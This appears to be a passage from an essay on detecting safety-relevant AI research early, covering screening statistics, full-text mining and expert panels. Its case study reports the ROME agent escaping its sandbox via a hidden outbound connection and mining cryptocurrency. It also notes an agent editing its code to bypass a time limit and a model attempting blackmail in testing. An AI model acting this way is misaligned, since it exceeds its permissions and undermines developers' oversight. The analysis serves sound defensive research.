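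If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the other 7,960 papers, it produces 398 false alarms. With the 32 relevant papers it finds, that makes 430 flagged papers and a precision of 7%. If it wrongly flags only 1%, there are about 80 false alarms and 112 flagged papers, and precision is 29%. At two hours per paper, reading all the flagged papers takes 860 hours in the first case and about 224 in the second.

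Researchers seldom test a filter on papers that are 99.5% irrelevant, because they would have to label thousands of papers to include a few relevant ones. Instead, they use an *enriched* test set, which has a much higher share of relevant papers. The next table compares the two filters on an enriched set of 1,000 papers, 300 of them relevant, and on the month's 8,000 papers.

| Irrelevant papers wrongly flagged | Precision on the enriched set | Precision in the live flow |
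|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 of 275 (87%) | 32 of 430 (7%) |
| 1% | 240 of 247 (97%) | 32 of 112 (29%) |

Each filter separates relevant from irrelevant papers equally well in both columns. Precision drops in the live flow because it has far more irrelevant papers for each relevant one, so there are more chances for false alarms. The filters also look almost equally good on the enriched set, but one of them would produce five times as many false alarms in use.

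*Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* reports that a commercial screening tool had a precision of 86% on 160 medical abstracts, but people had judged 119 of those relevant. The tool wrongly kept 17 of the 41 irrelevant abstracts. At that rate, it would raise about 3,300 false alarms in the invented month, and its precision would be about 1%.

ETO's test set was also enriched with relevant articles, since it drew partly on safety-related conferences, workshops and collections. About 31% of the test articles were relevant, and the published scores imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. If safety research made up 8.3% of incoming papers, as it did among the accepted papers of 2026, the same error rates would give a precision of about 36%. If it made up 0.5%, precision would be 3%. The classifier would probably do better in practice, because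 many of the irrelevant test articles were close to being about safety, and most incoming papers are easier to reject.

Recall may also be lower in live use than in testing, because classifiers learn to recognise the vocabulary of safety workshop papers, which papers that report safety-relevant results incidentally often don't use. Precision is easy to check by reading a sample of the flagged papers, but estimating recall requires searching the papers that the filter rejected.

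### Choosing a threshold

A classifier like ETO's gives each paper a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a paper to a reader. Language models can also produce scores. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025) asked three small models to rate each record numerically, which lets a reviewer choose the threshold. Lowering it raises recall but adds false alarms. Here are three invented settings of one filter, applied to the same month of 8,000 papers.

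| Threshold | Relevant papers found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 of 40 | 40 | 33% |
| Middle | 32 of 40 | 80 | 29% |
| Low | 38 of 40 | 398 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low finds six more relevant papers but adds 318 false alarms, or 53 for each extra find. If someone has to study every flagged paper for two hours, those 53 false alarms take 106 hours, which may be too much. If a reader can reject most false alarms in five minutes, they take between four and five hours, and the lower threshold seems worthwhile.

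The choice therefore depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose that one miss does as much harm as *w* false alarms, and that a paper has a probability *p* of being relevant. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *pw*, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Flagging is the better choice when *pw* is greater than 1 − *p*, or

*p* > 1 / (1 + *w*).

The threshold is 9% when *w* is 10 and just under 2% when *w* is 53. Choosing 50% because a paper above that threshold is "more likely than not" to be relevant means treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm.

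The formula works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 10% of the papers scored at 10% are relevant. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) found that the confidence of single language models was consistently poorly calibrated, even when their overall accuracy was high. A group should therefore choose its threshold by trying several values on papers it has already labelled, then test the chosen value on different papers. It should repeat both steps whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

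Choosing a model by its accuracy, the share of papers it classifies correctly, can be worse than choosing at random. In one medical review that *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) re-examines, a model rejected all 4,496 records and still had an accuracy of 96%, because only 172 of them were relevant. Another model found 82 of the 172 but wrongly flagged 281 others, and its accuracy was only 92%.

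Madeyski and colleagues also compared nine models on 24 reviews in software engineering, the field closest to machine learning for which there are measurements. The choice of measure made the largest difference in a review of 9,695 articles. The most accurate model missed 63% of the relevant articles, while the model that ranked first when each miss counted as much as ten false alarms missed 6%. The researchers suggest a weight of ten as a cautious default for systematic reviews, but think the people affected should set it for each case. The weight could reasonably be higher for early detection, since a missed paper might describe a broken safeguard that developers still rely on.

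### Two-stage designs

A group can keep the low threshold without reading every false alarm by having a second, more careful judge check the papers that pass the first filter. In the example, the low threshold passes 436 papers, 38 of them relevant. Suppose the second judge keeps 90% of the relevant papers and 10% of the others. That leaves about 74 papers, 34 of them relevant, for a precision of 46% and an overall recall of 85%. Compared with using the middle threshold alone, the group finds two more relevant papers and reads 38 fewer papers in total.

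The second judge has a higher false-alarm rate than the first filter because the irrelevant papers that reach it are the ones the filter misclassified. An error rate measured on ordinary papers would therefore be too optimistic. Recall also multiplies across the two stages, so the first stage needs very high recall, since a paper it rejects never reaches the judge.

Several projects already screen in stages. ETO counts an article as AI safety research only if its general AI classifier also selects it, and runs the two-prompt method for language models only on articles with the AI tag. For the first stage, a group could train a small model of its own. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, fine-tuned a model with 1.2 billion parameters on human decisions from one large review. On 8,277 records from that review, the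 model found 91% of the relevant studies and correctly rejected 86% of the others. Repeated runs gave identical answers. The model had probably trained on some of those records, so it might do worse on new papers.

Labeling training data for such a model takes a lot of work, but a larger model can help. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, people checked a language model's labels for cancer trials, which cut the number of articles they had to label by about 80%. A classifier trained on the checked labels did better than one trained on the language model's labels alone. A group could also skip training and use a cheap language model as the first filter. At the price Tran and colleagues paid, screening 8,000 abstracts a month would cost about $4.

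At that price, the main reason for a second stage is to save human time and to afford a judge that does more than skim an abstract. The judge could be a stronger model that reads the whole paper, a person, or several models together. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student course evaluations, had DeepSeek V4 Flash and a Mistral model screen papers without seeing each other's answers, and people then settled the disagreements. This catches a mistake only if one model makes it and the other doesn't, and models that read the same uninformative abstract are likely to make the same mistake.

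A group that combines two filters can keep papers that either one flags or only those that both flag. If each filter has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 5% of irrelevant papers, and their mistakes are independent, keeping papers that either one flags gives a recall of 96% and wrongly flags nearly 10% of irrelevant papers. Requiring both flags gives a recall of 64% and wrongly flags 0.25%. In practice, the filters' mistakes overlap, so the two rules differ less on both measures. Accepting either flag suits an early stage, where a missed paper is lost for good. Requiring both is safer near the end, if it is used at all.

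A paper that the filter can't classify should go to a person. Madeyski and colleagues recommend this for unusable model answers, and it makes sense for missing abstracts too. In the course-evaluation review, 602 of 1,484 records had no abstract and followed a separate route. The harder case is a paper with a good abstract that leaves out the important result, like the invented compression paper whose appendix mentions fewer refusals. Both stages would treat it as an ordinary compression paper, and a threshold low enough to let it through would also let through most of the month's other papers.

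## Finding results that the title and abstract do not mention

Screening titles and abstracts can't find a result that appears in neither. The clearest recent case is the ROME paper, *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). *Let It Flow* describes tools for training software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and code. ROME is an agent trained with these tools. The paper is 36 pages long and has 90 authors, from teams affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They report in section 3.1.4, about 15 pages in, that an agent took network actions nobody had asked for and used the project's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

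### The ROME incident

Wang and colleagues first learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. They suspected a badly configured network or an intruder, but the alerts recurred across several training runs with no clear timing pattern. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. They write that the task instructions contained no request for any of this and that the agent didn't need to do it to complete the tasks.

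The result easily meets the draft criterion. The answer to question 1 is yes because the agent did something harmful that nobody had requested. The answer to question 3 is also yes because the *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain the agent, didn't contain it. For question 5, anyone who lets agents run code during training should monitor outgoing traffic separately, because the first sign of trouble came from the firewall and not from the team's measurements of training progress.

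The authors didn't try to hide the incident, and even ask other researchers to pay sustained attention to the problem. But their abstract, at fewer than 200 words, covers the tools, the training method and ROME's benchmark scores. The closest it comes to mentioning the incident is the phrase "data composition protocols", which refers to the part of the paper where the passage appears. The conclusion doesn't mention the incident either, so someone who read only the abstract and conclusion would have missed it.

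### Sixty-five days

The paper went online on 31 December 2025, and the authors posted a revised version on 4 January. On 6 March 2026 Alexander Long, who runs the AI research company Pluralis, posted the passage on X. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), he called it an "insane sequence of statements buried in an Alibaba tech report".

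If the passage was in the first version, his post came 65 days later. arXiv's record of the paper doesn't list what changed in January, so the authors may have added the passage then, which would make the delay 61 days. At arXiv's average rate, about 18,600 other AI papers appeared in those 65 days.

The true detection delay may be shorter, because a reader could have understood the passage in January and told only colleagues. No one seems to have found a public mention from before March, but a short newsletter item would be easy to overlook.

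Long's post took about two months to appear, but press coverage began the next day with Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The Block published an article the day after that, and Semafor published *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) on 9 March.

Automated systems also picked up the paper, but they were little help. A website that lists preprints by researchers affiliated with Kavli institutes carried *Let It Flow* (2025) on the day it came out, apparently because an author's name matched. It reproduced the abstract, which does not mention the incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents that relies on news articles. Its entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, is dated 7 March, the same day as the Axios report. The entry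 summarises the incident accurately, but its machine-written explanation of why the event counts as an incident describes other events, including a wrongful-death lawsuit and agents that deleted emails, probably because the program drew on an article that covered several stories.

### Disagreement about the cause

Some readers doubted that the agent was responsible. They pointed out that a hidden connection out of Alibaba's cloud would be of little use to an agent already running there, but very useful to an outside attacker who wanted to get in. The agent might, for example, have installed a software package that an attacker had tampered with, and the package might have opened the connection.

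Wang and colleagues attribute the network activity to the agent because the traffic coincided with the agent's episodes and the model's logs show the agent starting the tool calls and code that led to it. This is good evidence against an independent intruder, whose traffic would not keep coinciding with particular episodes. It is much weaker evidence against a malicious package. If the agent had installed one, the traffic would still have begun during that episode, and the logs would still show the agent taking the step that led to it. The commands might settle the question, but the authors didn't publish them or say how many episodes were involved.

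It is also unclear which model misbehaved. The authors refer to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, but they describe the incident in the part of the paper about preparing training data. Some readers concluded that it was a larger model that was producing training examples for ROME.

A later post on X, which readers attributed to Alibaba, gave another account, in which a model that was supposed to investigate unusual processor use on a server had simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create something suspicious to investigate. This fits the authors' statement that no instruction requested mining, but it fits less well with their complaint that the mining took real computing power away from training and raised costs.

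Wang and colleagues call the agent's behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training but don't describe what the agent was trying to achieve. Some press reports offered explanations. The Block suggested the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Semafor connected the case to an old warning that powerful AI systems would seek resources and influence whatever their goals. But Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* said the trigger for the mining was unclear.

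Some readers also suspected that a language model had written the passage, because a detection program labelled it machine-written and most of the rest of the paper human-written. Even if the program was right, that is weak evidence about whether the incident happened, since many researchers have a model polish their English.

The dispute matters a lot to anyone who wants to use ROME as evidence that AI systems seek power, but much less for early detection. Whether the agent mined cryptocurrency on its own initiative, installed a malicious package or badly misread a security task, its actions led to unauthorised traffic that the sandbox failed to stop, so other developers would have had reason to check their own sandboxes.

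### Whether earlier methods would have found it

| Method | Outcome for the ROME paper | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watching arXiv | Collected | It is listed under artificial intelligence and language processing |
| The query "safe* OR align* OR jailbreak*" on title and abstract | Missed | None of the words appears |
| Following citations from safety papers | Probably missed | The passage on the incident cites nothing |
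| Ranking by early citation growth | Probably missed | The method favours papers that already have many citations |
| A classifier trained on ETO's labels | Probably rejected | The main subject isn't safety |
| A language model that reads the abstract | Probably rejected | The abstract contains no sign of the incident |
| Flagging every paper on training agents | Flagged | That is the paper's subject |
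| Watching developers' reports | Flagged, if Alibaba was on the list | It is a technical report on a developer's model |

The two filters that reject the paper would be working as intended, so a more accurate classifier would not help.

A keyword search for "sandbox", which is in the abstract, could have found the paper, but the word appears in many papers about agents. Searching section headings would have been more selective. The passage is in a section called "Safety-Aligned Data Composition", which matches two of the three query terms. However, many reports on new models have a section on safety, and most of them are routine. One reader suggested that this was why people had skipped the passage.

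A search through citations could have found ROME on its first day, but this was unlikely. The paper cites a survey of security threats to the tools that agents use, and someone checking the papers that cite this survey would still have had to pick ROME out from all the others. Another reference has "safe" in its title, but it is about a learning method that stays reliable when its data come from a different version of the model.

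The last two methods in the table would have flagged the paper on the first day, but they select by subject or by developer and do not indicate that anything is wrong. Reading a paper takes two hours, so few groups could read everything these methods flag. The methods help with early detection only if something cheaper than an expert can read the full text.

### Other incidental results

Some incidental results are noticed sooner than ROME's was. In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI posted a paper on a system meant to do machine learning research by itself. In a passage on running code safely, the researchers mentioned that the system had sometimes edited its own code to get around a time limit. Reporters covered this within days, probably because the company had also mentioned it in its announcement.

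Publicity from the developer seems to make a large difference to whether a result gets noticed. According to The Block, Anthropic disclosed in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during safety testing. Axios reported that findings about the model's behaviour drew a backlash that month. The tests were designed to look for such behaviour, so the blackmail wasn't an incidental result, and Anthropic presented it as a safety finding. The ROME team made no comparable announcement.

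Two delays, one of a few days and one of about two months, are far too few to estimate the usual delay. For most incidental results, we don't know when an outside reader first noticed them. For example, nobody seems to have recorded that date for the passage in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* report about coding agents that obtained published fixes. ROME's delay is known only because somebody eventually drew wide attention to the passage.

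### A proposal to mine technical papers

The idea of searching systematically for such passages predates the ROME paper. A proposal from the early days of ChatGPT recommends mining technical papers for "unintentional AI safety research", meaning work done for another purpose that contains safety-relevant information. Its main example is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to discover useful rules of thumb. Eurisko exploited a loophole in the rules of Traveller TCS, a role-playing game, and won the US national championship in 1981 and 1982. Lenat was studying how a program could improve its own methods, but the result is also an early example of a system following its instructions literally in a way nobody intended.

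The proposal gives several reasons for mining publications. Noticing a problem sooner gives researchers more time to work on it, and so many papers are published that important results may go unread. Safety researchers are also a small group and publish much of their work in the same places, so they may share blind spots that papers by outsiders would reveal. Technical papers could also test safety researchers' predictions, for example about whether a model can know something and still claim not to.

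According to the proposal, safety researchers already learn from technical work, but too informally to be efficient. One safety researcher replied that they did such searches "not at all systematically" and recommended an automatic paper recommender. But a recommender compares papers by subject, so it would have had the same trouble with ROME as the other methods that use only the abstract.

The proposal considers three ways to do the work and finds problems with all of them.

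- **Hired readers.** Experts would divide up the literature and read it. There are probably too few qualified people, and most would prefer to do other work.
- **Crowdsourcing.** Anyone could submit a find. The organisers might receive so many poor suggestions that they couldn't pick out the good ones, like police with a flooded tip line.
- **A language model.** A model would read new papers, explain why some might matter for safety, and learn from experts' feedback on its choices. It would send out regular reports and add its finds to a public, searchable collection.

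The language model seemed the most promising option, but the proposal lists many doubts about it. The model might not understand complex research or connect evidence from text, images and data. There might not be enough examples to train it. Experts could also pass on their own mistakes, since the model might stop reporting one kind of find if they wrongly gave it poor ratings. The proposal also raises the question of how to tell whether the system is working, but does not answer it.

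Some of these doubts are now weaker. Current models can follow written questions, so groups no longer have to train a model on thousands of examples. Current models can also read whole papers. Wang and colleagues tested their models with a limit of 262,144 *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that language models process. That is enough for about ten papers of 25,000 tokens each, and ROME is a small model by current standards. *The Guardrail* already uses a language model to screen new abstracts every day, so extending this to full texts is mainly a matter of cost and design.

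Experts who write fixed questions for a model can leave out a kind of result just as easily as experts who train a model by feedback, and the model will then miss it every time. But anyone can read the questions and object to them, which is much harder with preferences that a model has learned from ratings.

### Reading full texts by machine

A full-text search could work in six steps. The ROME paper shows what can go wrong at several of them.

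1. **Get the whole text, including appendices and footnotes.** arXiv offers the source files of many papers as well as PDFs. Source files are usually easier for a program to read, because text extracted from a PDF can come out in the wrong order.
2. **Split the paper into passages, with some overlap.** The passages should follow the paper's own sections where possible, and each should carry its section heading and the abstract for context. In the ROME paper, the first paragraph about the incident begins by saying that the behaviour arose without any instruction and ends with the agent starting the tool calls. A passage that held only the firewall alerts in between could look like an ordinary security problem.
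3. **Ask the same questions of every passage.** The first four questions of the draft criterion would do, with examples. The model should also say whether the authors observed the behaviour themselves, because many papers describe incidents that other people reported.
4. **Require a verbatim quotation for every yes.** If the model can't quote a supporting sentence, the answer counts as no.
5. **Check that the quotation exists.** An ordinary text search can do this, and it removes quotations that the model has invented. It has to ignore differences in spacing, hyphens and line breaks. In the ROME paper, a figure falls in the middle of a sentence in the same section as the incident, so text extracted from the PDF may have the caption inside the sentence. If the program can't match a quotation, it should ask the model for a shorter one before rejecting the answer.
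6. **Send what remains to a person.** The reader should see the quotation, the paragraphs around it and the question it answers, and then decide on question 5.

The quotation check shows only that the words are in the paper. After describing the incident, Wang and colleagues explain how they built test tasks that tempt an agent to do something unsafe, such as changing protected system files. A model could mistake that sentence for a report of a second incident and quote it. The quotation would pass the check, even though it describes a test scenario. The person at step 6 has to catch errors like this by reading the surrounding paragraphs.

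Requiring quotations would probably have exposed the fault in the OECD entry. Its explanation relies on a lawsuit, deleted emails and several other events, and a quoted sentence supporting any of them would have made it obvious that ROME wasn't involved.

The procedure still misses some results. A program that reads only text will miss a worrying trend that appears only in a chart. It may also miss a result spread over distant parts of a paper, such as a method described on page 4 and an unexplained number in a table on page 30. Running the questions once more on the whole paper would help find these scattered results. Authors could also hide instructions to the model in their text, so a group should have the model treat everything in a paper as material to examine, not as instructions.

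### What it would cost

The invented month of 8,000 AI papers gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the average paper has 25,000 tokens. A model that charges $2 per million tokens would read them all for

8,000 × 25,000 / 1,000,000 × $2 = $400.

The monthly cost is proportional to the model's price, so it would be $40 at $0.20 per million tokens and $2,000 at $10. Tran and colleagues paid about $0.0005 to screen each medical abstract. If a full paper is fifty times as long as an abstract plus its instructions, the same rate gives $200 a month. Repeating the instructions with every passage would add to the cost, as would the model's answers. Asking the four questions in separate requests would roughly quadruple it, so they should go in one request.

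Most of the expense is human time. If the search raises 80 false alarms a month and a person needs 20 minutes to dismiss each one, the work takes about 27 hours. Twenty minutes is plausible because the quotation lets the reader go straight to the passage. At two hours per paper, dismissing all 80 would take 160 hours.

Keeping the number down to 80 is harder than it looks, because a long paper gives the model many chances to make a mistake. If a paper has *n* passages and the model wrongly flags each one with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance that it wrongly flags the paper is

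1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If the model wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant passages, an irrelevant paper with ten passages has a 9.6% chance of being flagged at least once. If 40 of the 8,000 papers are relevant, the other 7,960 would produce about 760 false alarms, which would take more than 250 hours to dismiss. To keep the number of false alarms near 80, the model could wrongly flag only about one passage in a thousand. Mistakes in the same paper are probably not independent, so the real total would be somewhat lower, but it could still overwhelm a small group.

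A second model can remove most of these false alarms cheaply, because it reads only the flagged passages. If each is 2,500 tokens long, the 760 passages come to 1.9 million tokens, or about $19 at $10 per million. If the second model rejects nine in ten of the false alarms, 76 remain, which is close to the original figure. It would also reject some real finds, so a group should regularly read a sample of its rejections.

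These sums leave out recall, which nobody seems to have measured for a full-text search of this kind. Checking whether the procedure finds the ROME passage would not be a fair test, because the news coverage may be in a recent model's training data and the model could recognise the case from memory. A fairer test would use incidental results published after the model's training data ends, but somebody would first have to find them by another method.

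## Expert readers, newsletters and panels

After a machine searches the full text of papers, a person still has to decide whether a find matters. Many researchers skip the search and choose papers by judgement, alone, in small teams or on formal panels. An expert can see that a result is important even if its authors never say so, as Alexander Long did when he posted the ROME passage on X. But experts can read only a tiny share of new papers, and they often disagree about which ones are good.

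### Newsletters by single readers

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018 to summarise and comment on new AI alignment research. It had over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*, but seems to have stopped that year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes Import AI, which covers AI research in general. In *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Johannes Gasteiger picks the month's best safety papers on frontier models, the most capable available.

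| Newsletter | Who selects | How often | Size of an issue | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | Shah, with some contributors | Weekly | Varied | What alignment researchers would find useful to know |
| Import AI | Clark | Weekly | Four research items in issue 416, a short one | None in that issue |
| AI Safety at the Frontier | Gasteiger | Monthly | Seven papers in January 2026 | Mainly papers on machine learning and frontier models |

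Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) describes how he chose papers for the newsletter. After 145 issues, he had firmer views about what mattered and summarised fewer papers per issue, although more were coming out. He selected papers partly because they agreed with his own understanding of alignment, and he expected other researchers to pick "quite a different set". He told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work, since he often misjudged a paper's importance even by his own standards. When a paper had left him unimpressed, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it.

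Readers who prefer papers that fit their existing views tend to pass over the results that should change those views, which is a serious weakness in early detection.

The number of papers Gasteiger picks is a tighter limit. His seven papers are less than 0.1% of the AI papers that arXiv receives in an average month. In the invented month with 40 relevant papers, seven picks would give a recall of at most 17.5%. This isn't a failure, because Gasteiger is trying to recommend good reading, but readers can infer very little about a paper from its absence from the list. The ROME paper, for example, came out on the last day of December and isn't in the January issue.

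Five of the seven papers in *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) have authors from Anthropic, where Gasteiger (2025) works on alignment. He calls his selection "Obviously, subjective". One issue isn't enough to show that he favours colleagues, because Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research on frontier models. Testing for this would require comparing Anthropic's share of his picks with its share of all eligible papers over several months.

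Import AI is more likely to include incidental results because it isn't limited to safety. In *Import AI 416*, Clark covered a survey about AI governance, a collection of digitised books, a test of AI systems on business software, and CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known security flaws. The best agent succeeded on only 11.9% of CyberGym's flaws, but the agents' attempts also led the researchers to nine new flaws in six software projects. Clark's headline was that AI systems can find real vulnerabilities in widely used software. An expert reader can recognise that this finding matters more than the low success rate, which a hurried reader could take as reassuring.

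Newsletters also depend on someone having enough time. When Shah couldn't finish an issue every week, he recruited contributors, but over half of them later stopped writing summaries. Four months after Gasteiger's January issue, a newsletter directory still listed it as his latest. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) has several writers and was still coming out every two weeks in November 2026, but it covers general news, such as elections and lawsuits, and isn't meant to select papers.

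### The yearly shallow review

Arb Research publishes an annual "shallow review" of technical AI safety. The 2025 edition, the third, groups about 800 links into some 70 lines of research. The reviewers call it shallow because they spent about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the subjects.

*Methodology* explains how the reviewers collected the links. They took every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and all posts on the Alignment Forum. They added links from several newsletters, including Gasteiger's, and from a year of reading Twitter, for a total of about 3,300 candidates. A language model removed the ones that seemed irrelevant, and the reviewers went through the rest by hand. They found that the model had systematically left things out, even though they had told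 it to filter cautiously.

The model probably also made up some citation details. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* reported that their organisation's entry gave invented titles for three real links and cited a critique that didn't exist. The critique's web address was an obvious placeholder. Ten colleagues had reviewed the draft, and the team had asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best, but apparently none of them had checked that entry closely.

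The review is useful for learning what the field is doing, but it is slow. It covers the year that ended on 30 November 2025, so a paper published at a random time that year waited an average of six months before the period ended. The review also leaves out misuse and most tests of general abilities, so it would exclude a paper showing that models had become much better at helping someone build a weapon, even though that paper would pass question 2 of the draft criterion.

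The reviewers expect the field to eventually become too large for them to review by hand, even with help from language models. Their list had about 200 links in 2023 and 300 in 2024, and they say the jump to 800 came partly from searching harder.

### One reader with a language model

In 2026 a former financial trader who was new to AI safety tried to make the whole field searchable by having Claude, Anthropic's language model, build a database of safety papers published since 2020. Claude began with about 350 papers that it had found itself or taken from existing lists. The search then expanded to every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000 in all. Claude read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about AI safety, summarized each and tagged it by subject. The database now has nearly 4,000 papers. Reading them all at two hours each would take a person working full time about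 four years.

The trader uses the database to find earlier work and data for his own projects. In his own judgement, most of the papers contain little of substance. He advises against relying on the scores Claude gave the papers for novelty and usefulness.

Other researchers soon found that the database had few forum posts and nothing from Distill, an online journal known for its work on interpretability. The citation rule would also exclude most incidental results, because their authors seldom cite safety papers.

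### Horizon scans and the Delphi method

*Horizon scanning* is an organised search for early signs of developments that could become important. Many scans use a version of the *Delphi method*, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to combine expert opinions without letting the most senior or talkative person dominate. A typical scan has four steps.

1. **Nominate.** Each expert proposes a few items, with a short note on the evidence for each.
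2. **Score privately.** Everyone scores every item without seeing the others' scores.
3. **Discuss.** The organisers show the group how the scores were spread, and the experts give reasons for high and low ones. In a classic Delphi, they do this anonymously and in writing. Many scans hold a meeting instead.
4. **Score again.** Everyone rescores the items in private, and the group keeps those with the highest scores.

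Suppose five readers give a paper on training agents scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9 out of 10. The average is 4.2, so a group that kept only papers averaging 6 or more would drop it. If the group discusses the paper first, the reader who gave it 9 can explain that a passage on page 15 describes an agent opening a hidden connection to an outside computer, which the others had taken for a routine network fault. The other four then raise their scores to 5, 6, 7 and 7, which brings the average to 6.8. A group looking for safety-relevant results should therefore discuss the papers with the widest spread of scores as well as those with the highest averages.

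Conservation researchers have run such scans every year since 2009. In *A global biological conservation horizon scan of issues for 2023* (Sutherland and colleagues, 2023), 30 scientists and practitioners narrowed 102 topics to 15. Some early choices have held up well, such as microplastic pollution, which was in the first scan and later became a major public concern. But a few successes aren't enough to estimate recall, the share of important issues that the scans caught.

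No one seems to have published a full scan of this kind for individual machine learning results. The nearest example may be a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Clark summarises. The institute asked 53 specialists to rate more than 100 areas of AI safety and security research for importance and tractability. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities. Clark mentions no discussion or second round of scoring. The survey was about which research to fund, so it could not have identified a particular alarming paper.

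A small group could use the method on papers that a filter has already flagged. In the invented month, the more selective filter flags 112 papers, or about 26 a week. If five readers each spent five minutes scoring every flagged paper, the first round would take about 11 hours a week in total. They could then discuss only the few papers on which they disagreed most. The private first round is worth keeping even in a small group, because a reader who has heard a respected colleague dismiss a paper may not read as far as page 15.

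### International scientific reports

Governments also rely on panels of scientists to tell them what the evidence shows. The two largest efforts on AI are the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has helped lead both.

Over 100 experts contributed to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition of the report. They summarised existing research and had full control over the content. A panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advised Bengio, the chair. The report came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page lists an interim version from May 2024 and the first full edition from January 2025. The team also published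 two shorter updates in October and November 2025 so that readers didn't have to wait a year for recent findings.

A report with so many contributors needs a cut-off date, which for the first edition was 5 December 2024, about eight weeks before publication. Later that December, OpenAI announced early results from o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on several difficult tests. Bengio added a note about o3 to the finished report. The note shows that a panel can react quickly when necessary, but o3 was already famous. The panel would have left an obscure passage in a technical report until the next update or edition.

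The UN panel worked faster. Its 40 members took office in February 2026, first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited many preprints and company reports as well as peer-reviewed work. One was Anthropic's technical report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, 85 days before the panel's report. The panel also cited a page of company data dated 28 May, so it could add at least some evidence until about five weeks before publication.

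The wait will be longer for most results. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish its next annual report in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page, so a paper from June 2026 could wait almost a year to be covered. The panel can publish briefs on urgent subjects in the meantime, which would help if its members already knew about the paper.

The panel's standard of proof delays detection even more than its timetable does. Co-chair Maria Ressa said that members required broad scientific consensus before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). A new result that only one team has seen can hardly meet that standard. The panel acknowledges this problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence but may get it too late to act.

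The panel also doesn't explain how it weighs evidence, chooses priorities or handles disagreement, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They point out that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. For early detection, the lack of a record of disagreement may matter more. If three of the 40 members considered a new result alarming and the rest were unconvinced, other researchers would have good reason to test it, but they wouldn't learn about the disagreement from a report that presents only the consensus.

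Such panels are therefore poor at detecting new results, though they are good at giving authority to established ones. The UN sent the report to all 193 member states, many of which have few experts who could assess an advanced AI system.

### How often experts agree

The best evidence on how consistently experts judge machine learning papers comes from NeurIPS, whose organisers have twice had two committees review the same papers independently. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 they disagreed about 23% of 882 papers.

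Each committee in 2021 accepted only about 23% of the papers, so much of their agreement was due to chance. Choosing at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of the papers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.35, slightly below the estimate for ETO's annotators. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023), which analyses the second experiment, suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. Newsletter writers are far more selective than NeurIPS, so two equally competent writers could easily choose almost entirely different papers. However, experts might agree more often about whether a safeguard has failed than reviewers do about whether a paper deserves publication.

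### Whether experts can tell what will matter

Agreement among experts is of limited use if they agree on the wrong papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who had organised the first NeurIPS experiment, compared reviewers' scores with the number of citations papers later received. The scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

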